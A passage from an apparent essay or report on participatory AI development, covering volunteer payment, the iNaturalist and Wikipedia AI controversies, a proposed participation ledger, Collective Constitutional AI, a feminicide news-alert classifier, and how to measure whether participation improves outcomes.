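Participation as consultation means short projects, such as a workshop about a new building. Where a city requires a workshop before granting a permit, planners can hold one and ignore what people say. In participation as justice, designers and communities work together for years. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) adds that the communities help decide whether to build the model at all.

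Sloane and colleagues doubt that commercial AI can reach this standard. Companies make money by selling the same product in many places without their costs rising in proportion, but consultation adds a cost in each place. A company may therefore consult one community early on, then sell the product to others it never consulted.

Unpaid work and sham consultation need different remedies. A company could pay a focus group well and still ignore everything it said. Wikipedia's editors are unpaid, yet editors of Spanish Wikipedia had PatruBOT blocked when it made too many mistakes.

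Volunteers may also not want to be paid. In each of the three studies behind Wikibench, the tool for building a test set together, some editors declined the money on offer because they saw taking part as volunteer work for Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues paid people to label news about feminicide, and found that they also wanted other kinds of recognition:

| Project | Work | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|
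| Wikibench | One-hour interview | $30 |
| Wikibench | One-week trial, with an introductory session before and an interview after | $150 |
| Wikibench | About three hours of checking labels | $90 |
| Feminicide news | First workshop | None |
| Feminicide news | Later workshop and a preparatory meeting | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| Feminicide news | Labelling articles alone | $40, plus $50 to $150 for larger amounts |

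Some editors turned down $150, which is better evidence of how they feel about volunteering than a survey answer would be. But Kuo and colleagues do not report how many declined, and all of the editors already volunteered for Wikipedia. The dataset they built was also public and meant to serve their own community. They might well expect payment from a company that wanted the labels for a private product. This is a reason to ask who benefits most from participation, as *Power to the People?* recommends.

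Relying on unpaid work can also exclude people who can't give up an evening without pay, and because they never join, they can't tell the organisers that money was the problem. Offering payment that people can decline respects both those who need it and those who don't want it, although some organisers, such as American federal agencies running citizen science projects, aren't allowed to pay for volunteers' time.

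Gao and colleagues decided to pay contributors because they did not want to depend on goodwill, particularly in human rights activism, where people often feel they should sacrifice themselves. *Reimagining Data Work* reports that the first workshop was unpaid partly because 113 people had registered, and the universities would have struggled to pay so many people in so many countries. Later payments sometimes arrived late, and some researchers had to advance the money themselves. The same sum was worth far more in some countries than in others.

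The team considered paying for each article or hour of labelling but worried that this would reward speed and overlook the emotional strain of reading about killings. It chose a base payment, with extra money for people who labelled at least five articles. Someone who labelled one article received $40, while someone who labelled 60 could receive up to $190, a little over $3 an article. This protected people who worked slowly or stopped early, but those who labelled the most earned less per article.

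The participants had a lot of say over the categories but none over these rates. The researchers thought asking them would be a burden, since budgets and university rules left little to decide, but the researchers could still have asked how to divide a fixed sum. Most feedback on the payments was positive, and some participants were surprised to be paid, though the researchers recognise that others may have kept complaints to themselves.

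Every participant also appears by name in the paper's acknowledgements. In a survey, participants asked for training, mentoring and public recognition as well as money. A mention in an academic paper may help a researcher's career but do little for an activist, so it makes sense to ask people what kind of credit they would find useful.

### iNaturalist and the Google grant

In 2025, two non-profit organisations that depend on volunteers announced plans for generative AI, and both met with strong opposition.

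On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of wild plants, animals and fungi for others to help identify. Scientific American's *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant* reports that the site has more than 3.7 million users and 250 million observations, and that about 430,000 members identify species. The site already had a computer-vision model that suggested a species for each photograph.

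On 10 June 2025, iNaturalist announced a $1.5 million grant from Google's philanthropic arm to develop tools that would also explain those suggestions. For two similar frogs, for example, a tool might point out where a white stripe ends. The announcement implied that the AI would produce these explanations from comments members had written while identifying species. iNaturalist hoped to have a working demonstration by the end of the year. Google's programme gave 20 organisations a share of $30 million and six months of technical training (Carter, 2025, *Here's the next cohort of the Google.org Accelerator*).

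A year earlier, Scott Loarie (2024), iNaturalist's executive director, had already written on its blog that the organisation wanted to train models on members' images and remarks. He asked for feedback, and the first reply was "Exciting!" But only people who read the blog would have seen the post, and it described a distant prospect with no funder or deadline.

Members reacted very differently to the grant. They objected to generative AI's use of energy and water, which seemed especially out of place on a site for people who love nature. They also feared that it would generate false identification tips, and that people would treat its answers as authoritative and value expert taxonomists less. In the forum thread *What is this*, one member was disappointed that iNaturalist had not raised the plan with the community or its donors first, and suggested letting knowledgeable people write the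 guides instead.

Some members threatened to delete their accounts. This gave them some leverage, because iNaturalist has little to offer without their observations and expertise. But the member who wanted guides pointed out that deleting accounts also harms the data, which scientists use. Refusing by leaving therefore harms other people as well as the organisation.

iNaturalist apologised for communicating poorly. It promised not to give Google special access to members' data or replace human identification, and to abandon the demonstration if it proved unhelpful, damaged data quality or had an outsized environmental impact. In the forum, iNaturalist's leadership wrote that it had not yet worked out what role language models would play and was considering an opt-out. These promises did not satisfy everyone, partly because members still could not tell how it would use generative AI, or whether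 it would at all.

iNaturalist went ahead with the project and, in October 2025, invited members to try a demonstration of identification summaries (iNaturalist, 2025). Members could vote and comment on the summaries but could not correct or add tips, so an expert whose remarks had helped produce a misleading summary could not rewrite it. iNaturalist was exploring more direct ways to contribute.

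Some criticism was now about details. In the thread *Exploring New Ways to Learn from iNaturalist’s Community Expertise*, one member noted that the summaries used terms such as "globose" without explaining them. The member preferred Go Botany, a plant guide that links technical terms to definitions and has photographs taken by botanists to show the important features. By protesting, members had won assurances and a way to judge the results, but iNaturalist kept the grant and the aim behind it.

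### Wikipedia's AI summaries

Also in June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation told English Wikipedia's editors about a two-week trial of AI-written summaries, intended to make difficult articles easier to read. A small share of mobile readers could choose to see a simplified summary at the top of an article, labelled as unverified. The Foundation used one of Cohere's Aya models to write the summaries.

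Most editors who responded on one of their public discussion pages were strongly opposed. They argued that mistakes at the top of an article would damage Wikipedia's reputation, and that articles already began with a summary written by people. Some also objected that the Foundation was putting text they could not edit in the most prominent position on the page.

The Foundation paused the trial before it began, as *404 Media* reported on 11 June. Its staff admitted they should have introduced the idea better, and said they had no plans to bring summaries to Wikipedia without involving editors. In August, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete articles with clear signs of being written by AI and not checked by a person. The rule covers what people submit, so it would not by itself stop the Foundation from adding a feature to the site.

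Wikipedia's editors won more than iNaturalist's members did, probably in part because they already had established places and procedures for making decisions together. The Foundation's plan was also easier to stop because it was a short trial and did not depend on an outside grant. In both cases, however, the organisation asked for volunteers' views only after it had a plan, and volunteers had to protest to get the plan changed.

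Only a tiny fraction of iNaturalist's users commented, so it is unclear how well the protesters represented everyone else. On Wikipedia, the editors also decided on behalf of readers. The summaries were meant for people who find articles hard to follow, and because the trial was cancelled, nobody learned whether the summaries helped them. Editors had good reason to protect the accuracy of pages they maintain, but their right to refuse does not determine what readers need.

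### A ledger of who changed what

Most contributors never find out whether their advice changed anything. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a machine-readable "Participation Ledger" that would link each contribution to the changes it prompted, and each change to a test that people can repeat on later versions of the system.

Suppose a city uses an image generator to show residents how a square might look, and residents notice that its pictures leave out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would work as follows:

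1. It records the residents' complaint, along with what they have consented to and any payment they are due.
2. The developers change the system and link the change to the complaint.
3. They add a test, such as a set of prompts and a scoring guide for the paths in the resulting pictures.
4. They repeat the test on every new version and record the results.
5. If a later version fails, a community representative can issue a "capability voucher" asking the city to stop using that function until the developers fix it.

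Residents could also earn "participation credits" when their test catches a fault, and the city could convert these credits into payments. The credits would reward the continuing value of residents' work, whereas a workshop fee pays only for their time. People could receive credits under a pseudonym or as a group.

The ledger also lets contributors give more precise consent than Zooniverse's agreement does. A contributor could let developers use a prompt for testing but not for training, or only for non-commercial systems. Recording these limits would not enforce them, but a city could write them into its contract with a supplier.

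To see what such a ledger would add, Mushkani examined public documents from four AI projects in urban planning:

| Information | Reported | Partly reported | Not specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the project recruited people | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Participants' and intermediaries' roles | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Consent and privacy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Payment | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Links between contributions and changes | 0 | 3 | 1 |

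The missing details meant that outsiders could not check how a project treated people. They are not evidence of bad treatment, since the project may have paid people without mentioning it. Mushkani also wrote a data format for the ledger and confirmed that sample entries fitted it. No organisation had used the ledger, so there is no evidence yet that it gives contributors more influence or gets them paid. Mushkani suggests testing whether an independent reviewer can trace a contribution to its effects within a set time, and whether vouchers actually delay a release.

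Credit could be hard to assign for discoveries like Gravity Spy's Crown class, which volunteers and LIGO's experts found independently. A ledger could record what each of them did, but someone would still have to decide how much credit each person deserved. The ledger would also depend on developers honestly reporting what prompted each change.

Payment for recorded contributions could encourage people to submit many poor ones, and organisations might fill in every field without giving anyone more power. A permanent record also makes it harder for contributors to withdraw. Mushkani suggests storing only references to contributions in the ledger, so that a project could delete the originals. But the references could still expose someone who had criticised a powerful institution.

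Vouchers would bind only organisations that had agreed to honour them. A city could stop using its own image generator, but a voucher would have no effect on a company that had already downloaded the residents' prompts and trained another model on them.

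## Whether participation improves outcomes

A record of who changed what, however complete, cannot show whether the changes helped. Participation might help in four different ways, which accounts of successful projects often run together. Contributors may be more satisfied and trust the system more, the data may be better, the model may perform better, or the people whom the system affects may be better off. Each claim needs its own evidence:

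| Outcome | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Contributors' satisfaction and trust | Answers from everyone who joined, including people who left early, before and after they learn what the team decided |
| Quality of the data | A check by people or instruments with no part in the labelling |
| Performance of the model | The same kind of model trained on each version of the data, with a test that favours neither |
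| Results for people affected | Measurements from real use that also cover people who never took part |

A gain in one of these outcomes does not guarantee a gain in another. Volunteers may enjoy a workshop that does not improve the labels. Better labels may add little to a model that already has plenty of data, and a more accurate model does not help if patrollers ignore its scores. One outcome can even improve while another gets worse, as when Basque editors preferred a model that scored slightly worse. Results also depend on the choice of test. Wikibench's labels, for example, reversed Wikimedia's ranking of two models.

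### Giving participation the credit

Suppose a team trains a model with an F1 score of 0.70, spends three months revising its categories with volunteers, and ends up with a score of 0.78. The volunteers may deserve the credit. But the labellers also had three months' practice, the engineers kept fixing bugs, and the new categories may simply be easier to predict. Now suppose a similar team revised its categories without volunteers over the same three months and went from 0.70 to 0.76. The best estimate of what participation added is then

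(0.78 − 0.70) − (0.76 − 0.70) = 0.02

Without the second team, nobody could tell whether participation had added 0.08, 0.02 or nothing.

What counts as an improvement also depends on the comparison. A team can compare its participatory system with what it replaced, with a system experts designed on the same budget, or with one whose volunteers labelled data but had no say in the categories. WeBuildAI's replay of past donations compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers' old way of working.

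Comparing projects with and without participation cannot easily show whether it helps. Teams that invite participation may also have more time, money or interest in their users, and any of these could improve the system.

The problem is smaller for data such as ORBIT's videos by blind people or the examples in Aya's rarer languages, because developers often had no realistic way to get it without the contributors. But these cases show the value of people's contributions, not of giving them a say in decisions.

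### How much say people usually have

Evidence about participation also depends on how much people participated. In the 80 research projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, participation was mostly shallow. All 80 let people shape the user interface, for example by commenting on how the system explained its results, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example its type, features, objective or the threshold at which it acts.

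Contact was also brief. Only 18 of the 80 projects met the same people more than once, and three involved community members throughout. One practitioner told the researchers, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing. Finding that a two-hour session about screen layouts has no effect on accuracy would hardly be evidence against letting people redesign the labels.

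A newer collection of 131 projects looks very different. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, recorded the stages at which each project documented participation, and a project could count at several stages:

| Stage | Projects, out of 131 |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Data collection | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Model training | 16 |
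| Model development | 9 |

In Delgado and colleagues' sample, only eight of 80 projects (10%) involved people in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Mushkani's figure for problem formulation, three years later, is 65%, but these two figures aren't enough to conclude that participation deepened greatly in that time.

However, the two samples contain different kinds of project. Delgado and colleagues searched the proceedings of computing conferences for papers on designing AI systems with participatory methods. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, including public registers of algorithms and community rules for data. Mushkani also required documentary evidence that people could influence a decision, and excluded projects that only tested a product on users. These criteria remove many shallow projects from the sample.

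The periods also overlap, since some projects in the atlas began as early as 2006. The categories differ because the atlas has no separate stage for the interface. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census and that searching mainly in English and German favoured Europe and North America, which account for half of the projects.

In both samples, participants seldom helped build the model. Elmqvist and colleagues cite another review by Eric Corbett and colleagues that found most participatory AI research informs or consults people but rarely shares control with them.

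Volunteer science has a similar pattern. Chang (2026) examined 165 active ecological projects in the United Kingdom and found that most were contributory, meaning that volunteers collect data for projects designed by others. These were not necessarily AI projects, but they resemble the ones that supply photographs to wildlife classifiers. Because volunteers in contributory projects do not share in decisions, these projects provide little evidence about the effects of sharing them.

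### Evidence from ordinary software

Researchers have studied user participation in business software for far longer than in AI. Jun He and William King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, combined 82 studies and concluded that the benefits were minimal to moderate. Participation had a stronger effect on attitudes and behaviour, such as satisfaction with a system and willingness to use it, than on productivity.

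Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success*, combined 25 studies. They found that participation correlated moderately with a system's quality, its use, users' satisfaction and its impact on the organisation, but only minimally with its impact on individuals.

A later review sounds much more favourable. In *Does Involving Users in Software Development Really Influence System Success?*, Abelein, Sharp and Paech (2013) drew on 86 studies and counted 133 links between an aspect of user involvement and a measure of success, of which 123 (92%) were positive. They concluded that the effect was robust, and they encouraged developers to involve users as much as possible.

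That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks, because Abelein and colleagues counted only statistically significant correlations. Suppose the true correlation is 0.1, and 100 teams each study 50 people. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 in either direction to be significant. About ten teams would find a significant positive correlation, probably none would find a significant negative one, and the other 90 would find nothing conclusive. A reviewer who counted only the significant results would see almost unanimous support for an effect, and would see correlations at least about 2.8 times the true one. By contrast, Margrethe Olson and Blake Ives reviewed studies from 1959 to 1981 and found a positive correlation in only about a third.

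A correlation between user participation and good outcomes does not show that participation caused them. Managers may invite users into projects that already have generous budgets, and users who like a system may remember having more influence over it than they did.

Fifty of the 86 studies measured users' satisfaction, which is the easiest outcome to ask about. Eighteen measured use of the system and 17 measured its quality. Only one measured the quality of data, which volunteers in a labelling project affect most directly.

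Eight studies examined whether projects kept to their schedule and budget, and their results conflicted. Correlations between users' participation in the development process and keeping to schedule and budget ranged from −0.47 to 0.51. Participation was therefore associated with worse results in one study about as strongly as with better results in another, accounting for 22% and 26% of the variation respectively (the square of each correlation).

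Jun He and King suggest that participation can work in two ways, which call for different designs. If the aim is for people to accept a system, participation should make them feel that the system matters to them. If the aim is productivity, participation should give developers knowledge they lack. The Italian editors who explained that "ha" was an ordinary verb gave ORES's engineers this kind of knowledge. A workshop on the future of Wikipedia could have raised the editors' trust without uncovering the error with "ha".

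These findings transfer only partly to AI, because the people who help build a classifier are often not the ones who use it or are affected by it. An accounting clerk who helps design payroll software will probably use it and may also be the person it affects. But a newcomer whose edit is removed by a patroller using a classifier may never have heard of the people who labelled the training data.

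### A language model trained on the public's principles

One experiment came much closer to isolating what contributors changed. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a language model that differed only in their constitution, a written list of principles for the model to follow. Members of the American public supplied one list, and the other was the list that the AI company Anthropic used for its Claude models. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and the others at the Collective Intelligence Project.

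The public contributors were 1,002 adults whom a survey company recruited to match the population on age, sex, income and region, rather than volunteers with their own reasons for taking part. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a trial.

Panel members used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own statements after casting at least 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant.

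To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure that protects minorities. Polis sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, and each statement's score was the product of the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. If everyone in one group but only 60% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the statement would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, in which case 87% of all voters would have supported it.

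The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, these instructions guide the choice between two of the model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the chosen one. The two versions shared the same original training data, human feedback, settings and random seed.

The resulting models were very similar on most tests:

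| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics problems | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

An Elo score is a rating calculated from people's choices between two models. A model rated d points higher than the other should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. The two-point difference in helpfulness is therefore negligible. The 22-point difference in harm was only just statistically significant and corresponds to winning about 53% of the time. It is also unclear which model did better on harm, because *Collective Constitutional AI* labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

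The clearest difference was in social bias. One test used questions about people in situations that don't give enough information for an answer, to measure how much a model relies on stereotypes. The model with the public's principles was less biased on all nine dimensions tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. This fits its constitution, which, unlike Anthropic's list, emphasises answers that suit people with disabilities.

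All nine results agree, but they are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine coin tosses all landing heads, which happens only once in 512 attempts. The results come from one pair of models, and chance variation in training could have shifted several of them together. Training each version several times with different random seeds would have shown how large that variation is.

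The public's model reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public asked for impartiality in many of its principles, and a model that followed them would match people's political opinions less closely, so the lower score may mean that the model did what the public asked.

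The public's model was sometimes more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers had designed such questions to bring out differences, so the example does not show how often the two models would differ in ordinary use.

Because only the constitutions differed, the experiment is good evidence that a new set of principles can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public had to write them, since about half the concepts in the two lists overlapped and Anthropic's staff could have added a principle about disability themselves. A fairer test of whether it matters who writes the principles would ask several panels and several teams of experts to write constitutions from the same instructions, then train a model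 on each. Paid workers from another company compared the models, so the experiment also does not show whether panel members trusted the result more than an ordinary chatbot.

### Finding news of killings

Activists who used an alert system in their daily work provide evidence closer to real results. Before they studied how to label harmful reporting, most of the *Reimagining Data Work* team had worked with activists on tools for finding news about feminicide. Many of these activists keep their own records because official ones are poor, and they find cases by reading large amounts of distressing news.

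*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022) presents the project as an attempt to involve activists from the start, whereas fairness research has more often audited existing systems. Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the team interviewed ten activist groups and designed the tools with two of them. One partner supplied a search query and helped label articles as relevant or irrelevant, and other groups sent more examples. The team used these to train a classifier that estimates the probability that an article reports a feminicide.

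On 74 articles kept back for testing, the classifier was right 81% of the time and found 93% of the relevant articles. Because the test was so small, the true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 71% to 88%. There was no version built without activists to compare it with.

Seven groups then tried the system for eight weeks in 2021. The four that tracked all feminicides in a country or region found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The three that tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women in the United States sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the alerts cost them time. Each week, the groups rated how far they agreed that the tools had made their work easier or less taxing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

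| Cases the group tracked | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in an area (four groups) | 3.86 |

Dogan suggests several causes. Too few of the training articles may have been about Black and Indigenous women, the search query may have missed relevant reports, and journalists write about these victims differently or do not report their deaths at all.

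The problem is worse when relevant articles are rare. Suppose 1,000 articles match a group's search each day, and the classifier finds 93% of the relevant ones but wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 20 articles are relevant, about half of the alerts will be useful. If only one is relevant, the group will usually receive it along with about 20 false alarms. Whether the classifier saves or wastes a group's time can therefore depend on how many of the articles matching its search are relevant.

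The team responded by building specialised models with the groups for whom the first one had not worked. *News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes a two-stage model for killings by police. One classifier detects reports of police violence, and another, trained only on such reports, identifies the feminicides. In early evaluations, a much higher share of the specialised models' results were relevant, though the paper gives no figure.

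This comparison tested the effect of specialisation, not participation, because activists had helped with both the general and the specialised models. Participation did not prevent the original failure, and Dogan concludes that it cannot fully prevent such failures. But it did help the team notice this one, which was apparent from the weekly ratings and group discussions but not from the overall accuracy of 81%.

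By the time Bhargava and colleagues described the system, 26 groups were using it. For Women Count USA, it searched about 15,000 matching stories a day and passed on fewer than 1%. The group's founder, Dawn Wilcox, reported finding 38 cases in one week from unfamiliar sources. Ars Electronica's *Honorary Mention* describes plans for a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya.

Newly recorded cases are a more meaningful result for activists than a classification score, but nobody measured how many the groups would have found without the alerts. Switching the alerts on and off in randomly chosen weeks could have given an estimate. It would take much longer to learn whether better records lead to better policy or help victims' families.

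### Time, money and unpaid organising

The alert system also shows that participation creates obligations. Its main news source had serious problems in late 2021 and early 2022. Activists received no stories from it for more than three months, and use of the system fell. Bhargava and colleagues worried about the effect on their partners, since people who rearrange their work around a tool suffer when it stops working.

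Participation also takes up contributors' time. During the eight-week trial, the team asked each group to attend an introduction, a mid-trial discussion and a final meeting, and to fill in a weekly survey. The meetings and surveys gave the researchers most of their evidence, but the groups were already short of time.

Such costs affect who can stay involved. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in Montréal for *Co-Producing AI*, where one participant said that monthly meetings would be sustainable only if the budget covered community members' childcare and travel. The 20 people at the workshops were mostly researchers and industry practitioners, so they are better placed to describe organisers' difficulties than those of volunteers with small children.

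Participatory projects can be difficult for researchers too. Delgado and colleagues interviewed researchers who described semester-long projects, pressure to publish quickly, and funding that could run out before they had built a relationship with anyone. One had planned a project of several years, hoping that outside money would arrive later. If it doesn't, contributors may have spent months on a system that nobody finishes.

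Chang interviewed 14 women who volunteer for ecological projects and found that many also mentored newcomers, coordinated other volunteers and organised outreach, and that this work was recognised unevenly. A cost comparison that counts only staff salaries and labels leaves this work out.

Participation may still be worth the time it takes. If contributors discover a missing category early, they may save the team from relabelling thousands of items. A fair comparison must include both the hours spent in discussion and the work that the discussion saved.

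### A study that could settle the question

Suppose a charity wants a model to find comments that demean disabled people on its public forum. It recruits 360 volunteers who agree beforehand to accept any of three arrangements, and randomly divides them into 24 groups of 15. Each group works with a different expert, and each volunteer gives 12 hours:

| Eight groups in each arrangement | Who controls the label scheme | Volunteers' time |
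|---|---|---|
| Fixed scheme | The expert writes it once | 12 hours of labelling |
| Expert revision | The expert revises it three times after studying the volunteers' labels | 12 hours of labelling |
| Shared revision | Volunteers and the expert revise it three times, and the volunteers have the final vote | 6 hours of labelling and 6 of discussion |

Comparing fixed category schemes with schemes revised by experts would show what revision achieves. Researchers could then compare expert revision with revision by experts and volunteers together to see what giving volunteers a say adds.

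Under this arrangement, discussion also takes time that a group could spend labelling. Six hours from each of 15 people is 90 hours. If people make 100 judgements an hour and three people judge each comment, a group could have labelled another 3,000 comments in that time. The researchers should train the same kind of model twice for each group, once on all its labels and once on an equal number from every group. If shared revision produced the better model only when the numbers were equal, its categories would be better, but not by enough to make up for the lost labels.

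The charity could test the models on the judgements of forum members who took no part, since no group's own labels would make a fair test. It could draw a random sample of these members, with extra places for disabled members, and ask them simply whether a moderator should look at each of 1,000 new comments. Every model would flag the same number of comments, so that none could score higher by flagging more. For each model, the main result would be the share it flagged of the comments members wanted checked. The researchers should report disabled members' judgements separately.

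The study needs several groups in each arrangement because 15 people who agree on one scheme produce one scheme. Suppose the scores of groups under the same arrangement have a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two arrangements would then have a standard error of

0.03 × √(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.015

A study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.045, but would usually miss one of 0.02. If the charity cared about a difference that small, it would need many more groups. Without them, it should report a null result as "no large effect", not as proof that participation makes no difference.

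The researchers should ask all 360 volunteers about their satisfaction and trust, including those who drop out. If half the people in the discussion groups left and the rest were very satisfied, averaging only the remaining responses would be misleading. Some volunteers in each group could also label a second batch without conferring, to show whether people can apply the final scheme consistently.

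Measuring the effect on people who use the forum would require a second stage. The charity could randomly assign sections of the forum to models from the three arrangements, without telling moderators which model each section used. It would then check random samples of posts for missed insults and wrongful removals, and record whether disabled members kept posting. Using a typical model from each arrangement, rather than the best, would keep one lucky group from deciding the result.

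Faults like the one in the Basque model can take a year to surface, so this stage should last at least a year, and volunteers in the shared-revision sections should still be able to change the scheme during it.
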